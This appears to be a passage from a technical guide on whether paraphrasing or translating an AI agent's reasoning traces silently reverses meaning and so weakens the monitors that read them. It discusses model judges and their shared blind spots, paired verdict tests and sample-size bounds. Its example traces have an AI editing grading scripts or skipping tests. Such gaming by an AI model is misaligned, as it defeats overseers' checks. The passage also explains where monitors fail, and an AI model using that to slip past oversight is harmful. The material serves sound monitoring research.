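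The newest models are probably better judges than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the few published results for newer models still include many mistakes. GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors in Thellmann and colleagues' exam questions. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark errors in translations from English into Arabic dialects, with two other models adjusting where each error began and ended. In tests before the final competition, the system missed 34% of the passages that people had marked, and 52% of the passages it flagged matched none of theirs. A yes-or-no judge would probably have lower error rates, because locating an error is harder than saying that a sentence contains one.

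### When one judge checks another

Overseers who can't afford human reviewers may use a second model to check whether a rewrite is faithful. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) did this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a study of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated text. They found that paraphrases judged faithful could still pass on a trait, so a judgment of faithfulness doesn't show that hidden signals are gone.

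GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased short sentences, some on neutral subjects and some hostile to dolphins or eagles. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for fidelity, and the researchers kept those above 0.95. GPT-5-mini then scored the paraphrases again with the same cut-off. For the hostile sentences, the researchers also prompted it to look for reversed or softened sentiment.

GPT-5-mini rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. The researchers also report a "false negative rate" of 35% to 52% for the hostile sentences, which sounds as if the first judge missed up to half of the bad paraphrases. It means nearly the opposite. In this study a "negative" is a rejected paraphrase, so a false negative is one that GPT-4o-mini threw out and GPT-5-mini would have kept. The two rates also have different denominators:

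false discovery rate = accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by GPT-5-mini ÷ all accepted by GPT-4o-mini

"false negative rate" = rejected by GPT-4o-mini but accepted by GPT-5-mini ÷ all rejected by GPT-4o-mini

The 52% comes from one of the sets about eagles. For every 1,000 paraphrases in that set, the published rates give these counts:

| | GPT-5-mini accepted | GPT-5-mini rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
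| GPT-4o-mini accepted | 383 | 6 | 389 |
| GPT-4o-mini rejected | 320 | 291 | 611 |

An overseer who worries about silent inversions needs a third rate, the share of bad paraphrases that the first judge let through. If GPT-5-mini was always right, there were 297 bad paraphrases and GPT-4o-mini let through 6 of them, or 2%. In one set of neutral sentences, the false discovery rate was also 2% and the "false negative rate" was only 9%. But GPT-4o-mini accepted far more of those paraphrases and, by the same calculation, let through 11% of the bad ones, a larger share even though the other two rates looked less alarming.

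But GPT-5-mini was not always right. In the two sets that the researchers inspected most closely, it rejected 68 paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, and they found softened or reversed sentiment in only nine. One of the nine was a clear silent inversion. The original recommended "reallocating dolphin budgets" for the good of ecosystems, and the paraphrase, which GPT-4o-mini had scored above 0.95, recommended "redirecting funds towards dolphins". Both judges may have missed other inversions, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that no human reviewers checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

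### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate judge will raise mostly false alarms if reversals are rare. Suppose a rewriter reverses 0.5% of sentences, and the judge catches 90% of the reversals and wrongly flags 2% of faithful sentences. In 10,000 sentences, the judge would give these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reversed sentences | 45 | 5 |
| 9,950 faithful sentences | 199 | 9,751 |

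The share of flags that are real is:

45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

More than 80% of the flags are false because there are 199 faithful sentences for every reversed one. If the rewriter reversed 5% of sentences instead of 0.5%, about 70% of the same judge's flags would be correct. At the original rate, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of faithful sentences for at least half of its flags to be correct.

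The judge may still be good enough even if only 18% of its flags are correct. A person would have to check 244 sentences instead of 10,000 and would find 45 of the 50 reversals. But reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may stop reading the flags carefully.

Klein's results suggest that these rates are plausible for short texts if the judge answers a narrow question. When Klein replaced neutral words in product reviews with synonyms, the judges wrongly reported a changed opinion in only 1% to 2% of cases. But when their answers about fluency and strength also counted, they rejected 12% to 29% of the same reviews. These broader rules caught 84% to 92% of the planted reversals, and Klein doesn't report how many the opinion question alone would have caught. With a 12% false alarm rate, under 4% of flags in the example above would be real.

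A judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss changes in meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge and human experts agreed 94% of the time on whether altered test questions had kept their meaning, but very few of the questions had lost it. If only 0.5% of sentences have their meaning reversed, a judge that passes every sentence is right 99.5% of the time.

Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, saw something like this effect in real reasoning traces. They had GPT-5.2 look for errors in the reasoning that a smaller model wrote while translating from English. The judge read each trace five times, and an error counted only if at least three readings found it. It flagged an average of 6.4 errors per trace for Urdu and 1.4 for Spanish. Bilingual reviewers upheld 176 of 189 sampled Urdu flags (93%) but only 29 of 58 Spanish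 ones (50%). The higher error rate in Urdu would produce such a gap even if the judge were equally good in both languages, and the reviewers' standards may also have differed. The errors came from the model's own reasoning, not from rewriting it.

### Blind spots that judges share

A second judge could remove most false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both judges had the rates in the example and overseers kept only the sentences that both flagged, about 40 of the 45 real flags and 4 of the 199 false ones would remain, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be real. Checking every sentence that either judge flagged would instead cut the missed reversals from 5 to about 0.5 on average.

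But language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. This is close to what a fidelity judge does. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was no better than its best single judge.

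Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so these error rates would overstate the errors on clear reversals. The correlation is still a reason not to count two matching verdicts as two independent pieces of evidence.

The rewriter and the judge can also misunderstand a sentence in the same way, which is worse for overseers because it hides the errors they are looking for. If the rewriter understands a sentence but accidentally drops a "not", a judge that compares the two versions has a good chance of noticing. But if the rewriter misunderstands "I don't think the ban on editing tests applies here" and writes "I think I'm not allowed to edit tests here", a judge that makes the same mistake will conclude that the two versions match. The more often this happens, the more the judge will overstate how faithful the rewriter is.

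Judges have also approved their own mistakes in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. They were especially lenient toward models from the same company or family. In Klein's experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote changes meant to make an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, then accepted most of them when judging. Qwen3.8-27B accepted 18%. The difference could arise because gpt-oss-120b has the same blind spot when writing and judging, or because it is a more lenient judge overall.

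Using a judge from another company is sensible but doesn't make its errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In translation, two models may also be weak in the same language because both were trained on little text in it. If the original trace is in Swahili, the judge has to read Swahili well enough to catch mistakes the translator made because its Swahili was weak.

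Testing a judge on planted errors doesn't show how often it misses errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the rewriter, because a model that can reverse a sentence's meaning on request usually understands the sentence. A judge could catch 90% of planted reversals and far fewer of those caused by a shared misunderstanding. More judges won't catch the rest if they misread the same sentences, so human reviewers need to spend some of their time checking sentences that every judge has passed.

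## Testing the whole rewriting step before relying on it

Automatic scores and model judges compare the rewritten text with the original. Overseers also need to know whether the monitor still reaches the right verdict, and the most direct test is to run it on the same traces before and after rewriting.

### An order to work in

1. Collect traces whose outcomes you know from something other than the trace, such as a log of which files the model changed. Include traces with and without misbehaviour.
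2. Have two people mark the decisive sentences in the originals before anyone runs the rewriter.
3. For some of those sentences, write a second version of the trace that differs only in polarity.
4. Rewrite everything with the model, prompt and settings that you will use in practice.
5. Run the monitor on each original and each rewrite in separate calls, and record both verdicts.
6. Have people read every case where the two verdicts differ, and a sample of cases where they agree.

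Real misbehaviour is rare, so overseers may fill the first step with staged examples, but these can be recognisable from their wording alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent made its mistake. One test used 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, each with an error injected by the test's designers. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step in isolation found the faulty step in every log, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 59%. In another test, a similar classifier found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. A monitor could likewise recognise staged misbehaviour by its style, and would then keep flagging it even after a rewriter had reversed the decisive sentence.

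Matched pairs help show whether a monitor is responding to meaning rather than style, because the two traces in each pair share a style. Suppose one trace contains "I have not touched the grading script" and the other contains "I have touched the grading script". The monitor should pass the first and flag the second, both before and after rewriting. If it gives both originals the same verdict, either the sentence isn't decisive in that trace or it is decisive but doesn't affect the monitor's verdict. If the monitor separates the originals but not the rewrites, the rewriter has probably removed the difference in meaning.

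The pairs need checking by hand. *INVAR-Agri* used a model to remove negatives from translated farm machinery manuals, and some of the results were absurd, such as an instruction to transport people on the machine. In Czech and Slovenian, removing the negative from a verb can leave a word like "nobody" that keeps the sentence negative. In a trace, any later remark that the script was untouched would also have to change. For these pairs, the monitor should see only the trace, because the model's recorded actions will contradict one of the two versions.

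Translation is harder to test because a monitor that needs a translation can't reliably judge the original. One solution is to start with English traces, pay someone to translate them into Swahili, and have the rewriter translate them back. The monitor can then judge both the original trace and the back-translation in English. A person's Swahili is likely to be cleaner than a model's, so this test would probably make the rewriter look a little better than it is.

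### Comparing verdicts in pairs

Suppose the test includes 200 traces with misbehaviour. The monitor flags 170 of the originals and 164 of the rewrites, a net loss of 6. The verdicts might break down like this:

| | Rewrite flagged | Rewrite passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Original passed | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

After rewriting, the monitor missed 10 cases it had caught before and caught 4 it had missed, a net loss of 6 catches. The same totals could come from 6 lost catches and no new ones, or from 36 lost and 30 new. In the last case, a third of all verdicts would have changed. Rewriting loss, as defined earlier, is also a net figure, so overseers should report the lost and new catches beside it. They need a second table for the traces without misbehaviour, to count false alarms.

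McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the verdicts that changed. If rewriting favoured neither direction, each change would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 is:

p = 2 × P(4 or fewer heads in 14 tosses) ≈ 0.18

That could easily be luck. A split of 6 to 0 would have the same net loss but a p-value of 0.03. Someone should still read the 10 traces behind the lost catches, because a single sentence with its meaning reversed is an error whether or not the total is significant.

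Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the rewriter, because a monitor can give different verdicts on the same text. Overseers should therefore run the monitor twice on the original text and count how many verdicts differ.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran a paired test much like this one, though on question answering. A model answered questions by combining facts from several passages and wrote a rationale, a short explanation of its answer. A verifier then read the passages, the answer and the rationale, and judged whether the answer was supported. The researchers changed only the rationale. These are the results for 200 questions from a dataset called MuSiQue, with the last two columns worked out from the published percentages:

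| Rationale | Answers judged supported | Verdicts changed | Support lost | Support gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5% | – | – | – |
| Paraphrased | 84.5% | 4% | 5 | 3 |
| Removed | 86.5% | 14% | 13 | 15 |
| A name, date or similar detail replaced | 46.5% | 41% | 80 | 2 |

Paraphrasing the rationale and deleting it each changed the total by one percentage point, but deleting it changed more than three times as many verdicts as paraphrasing it did. Comparing only the totals would have made the two seem equally harmless.

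Stable verdicts are also weak evidence that the paraphrases were accurate. People accepted 36 of the 50 paraphrases they checked by a strict standard and 43 by a lenient one, yet paraphrasing changed at most 4% of verdicts on any of the three datasets. The verifier could also use the passages, whereas a monitor that reads "I have not touched the grading script" may have no other evidence of whether that is true.

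The verifier's instructions also mattered. Planted factual errors changed 34% to 55% of verdicts when the verifier was instructed to check the rationale, but 10% to 22% when it was instructed only to judge whether the answer was supported. A monitor can therefore look robust to rewriting because it makes little use of the trace, which is another reason to include matched pairs.

### What the paraphrase audits found

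Other researchers in 2026 checked samples of paraphrases as a side task, usually to show that an experiment's materials were sound. The check closest to what overseers need is in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased the opening part of reasoning traces, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reasoning steps were still equivalent. GPT-5.1 accepted 92% of the logic traces, 93% of the maths traces and 98% of the science traces. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, also checks paraphrased descriptions of the tools' inputs.

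| Audit | Text paraphrased | Who checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | Explanations of answers | People | 14 of 50 (strict), 7 of 50 (lenient) |
| Xu and Gao | One step of an agent's reasoning | People | 4 of 60, all for slight differences |
| von Recum and colleagues | Reasoning traces | GPT-5.1 | 17 of 300 |
| *AgentRobustBench* | Descriptions of tool inputs | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 50 |

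The rejection rates range from 0% to 28%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in standards and text length, since a long trace can contain more errors than a one-line description. None of the four audits reports a separate count of reversed statements.

Von Recum and colleagues found that a judge of equivalence can accept paraphrases that remove much of the doubt in the original reasoning. They had a model label sentences that cast doubt on the reasoning so far, such as "wait, that can't be right". These sentences made up 15.3% of ordinary traces but only 6.8% of the paraphrased text, and GPT-5.1 still accepted most of the traces. Models that continued from the paraphrases also expressed less doubt and got fewer answers right. A monitor reading such a paraphrase could mistake a tentative idea for a settled plan. But overseers can't assume that paraphrasing always makes a model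 sound more confident, because Roger's paraphraser turned a pause to double-check into "This is wrong".

### How small error rates add up

The formula that gave the odds of damage to a long paraphrase also works for single sentences. If a rewriter reverses each one independently with probability p, the chance of at least one reversal in n sentences is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If rewriting reverses the meaning of 0.1% of sentences, a 500-sentence trace has a 39% chance of containing at least one reversal. Most reversals would do no harm. If only five sentences in the trace are decisive, the chance that at least one of them is reversed is 0.5%. That chance rises to 4.9% if rewriting reverses 1% of sentences, which would affect about 10 traces in a test with 200 bad ones. Both per-sentence rates are below the upper limits that Nguyen and colleagues found when small models translated single sentences.

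Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a translator that mishandles one construction will do so wherever it occurs. Suppose 1,000 traces of 500 sentences each contain a total of 500 inversions. If the inversions are independent, they affect about 390 traces. If they all come from one construction that appears ten times in each of 50 traces, they affect only 50, so assuming independence greatly overstates the share of damaged traces. But the damage to those 50 is worse, because the statements that could have contradicted an inverted sentence may be inverted too.

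Whatever the pattern of reversals, the chance of at least one can't exceed n × p, where n is the number of sentences and p is their average reversal rate. This limit is 50% and 5% in the two main examples. Using the whole trace's average rate for decisive sentences would be a more serious mistake than misjudging the pattern. Decisive sentences often combine negatives, permissions and hedges, so a rewriter may reverse them more often than ordinary ones. If their rate is 5% and reversals are independent, the chance of at least one among five is 23%, even if the average over the whole trace is far lower.

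### How many clean sentences are enough

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean sentences, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean sentences. The clean result for 50 descriptions in *AgentRobustBench* is consistent with a true failure rate of up to nearly 6%, even if GPT-5.4 judged them all correctly.

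One reversal among the 3,000 sentences raises the bound to about 0.16%. The overseer would then need to test roughly 4,700 sentences in total, with no further reversals, to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the checkers notice every reversal. If they notice 80%, 3,000 apparently clean sentences bound the rate at only 0.125%. It also assumes that the sentences are independent, which sentences from one trace are not. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

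effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sentences read from each trace, and r is the correlation between errors in the same trace. If r is 0.01, reading six whole traces of 500 sentences gives about as much information as reading 500 independent sentences. Reading 10 sentences from each of 300 traces, which is also 3,000 sentences in total, gives about as much as reading 2,750 independent ones. Overseers who can read only a fixed number of sentences should therefore read a few from each of many traces.

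### Cheaper safeguards

A full test takes days of human work, and its results apply only to the rewriter as it was when tested. Overseers can run quicker checks on every trace, but each misses a particular kind of error.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of numbers | 30 minutes becoming 300 minutes | Reversals that leave the numbers alone |
| Length filter | Skipped passages | A lost "not" |
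| Translating back | Errors that survive the return trip | Errors that the second translation repairs |
| Asking the same questions of both texts | Reversals that change an answer | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Two-way entailment | Claims reversed, strengthened or weakened | Changes that depend on context elsewhere in the trace |
| Second rewriter | Accidental slips | Misreadings that both rewriters share |
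| Original kept beside the rewrite | Errors in passages that someone looks up | Everything else |

Number matching raises few false alarms on short paraphrases. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, compared the numbers in 400 paraphrased questions with those in the originals. The check flagged 13 paraphrases, but the quantity was unchanged in all of them, as when "a decade" became "10 years". Six other paraphrases broke off mid-sentence and apparently passed the check, though a length filter might have caught them.

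Automated checks can wrongly flag formatting changes as errors. In *INVAR-Agri*, a rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as adding a thousands separator.

A paraphrase can keep every number in a maths problem and still change its meaning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accepted a paraphrased problem only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved both versions, and its two answers agreed in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and problem set. Some of the disagreements may come from Gemini's mistakes rather than from changes in meaning.

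#### Translating back

A back-translated Swahili trace still has to be compared with the Swahili original, and the second translation may have hidden the error by repairing it. *INVAR-Agri* tested for such repairs by planting 5,332 errors in manuals in 24 languages. A small general-purpose model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the damaged sentences back into English. Excluding errors that dropped a condition, which the automatic scoring couldn't measure reliably, 87% were still visible in the English. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, only 67% were still visible.

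Training harmed the translation of obligations most. Where the damaged text had "should" instead of "must", the untrained model preserved the error 94% of the time and the trained model 30%. The trained model translated an Estonian sentence saying that used oil "should" be collected as "must", because manuals normally use that word. Training still raised the model's COMET score from 80 to 85.

A translator of reasoning traces could make the same kind of repair. "I should not skip the test" is more typical of a coding model than "I should skip the test", so a translator trained on well-behaved traces might add a "not". That would hide the sentence the monitor is looking for, and it could happen as easily in the first translation as in the second.

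The same small model did much better when trained to compare the two texts directly and report differences. In tests with planted errors, it caught 90% of them, again excluding conditions, and 98% of the lost negatives. But when the author checked 20 of its alerts on real Finnish translations, 19 were false, mostly because Finnish expresses obligation and negation differently from English.

#### Asking the same questions of both texts

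In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model writes questions about an English sentence, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. Differing answers suggest an error. On biomedical translations, decisions based on this method agreed with professional translators' labels 76% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other automatic methods.

The results are less encouraging for single reversals. Average overlap between the two sets of answers was 0.74 for translations without errors and only slightly lower, 0.69, for those with critical errors. When the researchers set the limit at one mismatched answer, only 42% of decisions were right. A limit of five raised that to 74%, but one reversed sentence may change only one answer. Only 16% of sampled questions from their COVID-19 material were about whether something was true, the kind most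 likely to expose a lost negative.

Ki and colleagues expected a good translator to add errors when back-translating more often than it hid errors in the first translation. *INVAR-Agri* gives reason to doubt that, at least for a small model trained on the same kind of text. Overseers who paraphrase don't need a back-translation, since both texts are in the same language.

They can also write better questions than a general-purpose generator would. For a monitor that looks for cheating, a fixed list might include "Did the model change the grading script?" and "Did the user approve the change?", each answered only "yes", "no" or "not stated". Requiring the answers to match exactly prevents "did change" and "did not change" from being scored as similar because they share most of their words. The list will still miss any misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

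#### Entailment, second rewriters and the original

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A two-way entailment check accepts a rewrite only if it and the original entail each other, so it should reject a rewrite that turns "might" into "will" or drops a "not". But a model has to make this judgement, and when Kohli's panel of nine models did so, all nine sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. A strict check will also reject many harmless changes, because few natural paraphrases are exactly equivalent.

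A second rewriter helps if its errors differ from the first's. If two rewriters each reverse the meaning of 1% of sentences, and their errors are independent, both would reverse the same sentence only once in 10,000. A model from another family is a better second rewriter than another sample from the same model. When Singh and colleagues asked one model for two paraphrases of each question, it returned the same wording for 138 of 200 questions.

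Overseers should always keep the original reasoning, since doing so takes almost no effort. If each rewritten sentence links to its source, a person can check a suspicious passage in seconds, and overseers can redo the trace later with a better translator. If the paraphrasing is meant to stop the model from using hidden signals, the model must not read the original.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a count of silent inversions in paraphrased or translated reasoning traces. The audit by von Recum and colleagues comes closest, but it used a model that gave each trace a single verdict and could reject it for any change in the reasoning.

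One team could estimate the number for one rewriter and one prompt. The team would take 300 traces from agents working with files, accounts and permissions, have the rewriter process each trace whole, and draw 10 sentences at random from each. They should draw from all sentences, not only those with a negative, because the rewriter can add a "not" as well as drop one. Two readers would compare each sentence with its rewrite, seeing some of the surrounding text, and label the meaning as kept, reversed, changed in another way, or visibly garbled. A third would settle disagreements. Without telling the readers, the team would also mix in another 100 pairs with planted reversals to estimate roughly how many reversals the readers miss.

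At half a minute per pair, the first two readers would need about 52 hours in total. If the readers found no reversals, that would put the rate below roughly 0.1%, with a small allowance for missed errors and for sentences that come from the same trace. If they found thirty, the estimate would be near 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 1.4%. Readers checking translations would have to be bilingual.

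A random sample would contain few decisive sentences, the ones that determine the verdict. If a trace of 500 sentences has five, the 3,000 sampled sentences would include only about 30, and even if all 30 were clean, the rate could still be as high as 10%. The researchers should therefore add one decisive sentence from each of the 300 traces. That takes another five hours of reading and, if all 300 are clean, bounds the rate for decisive sentences at 1%. An overseer who can check only one of the two samples should choose the decisive sentences.
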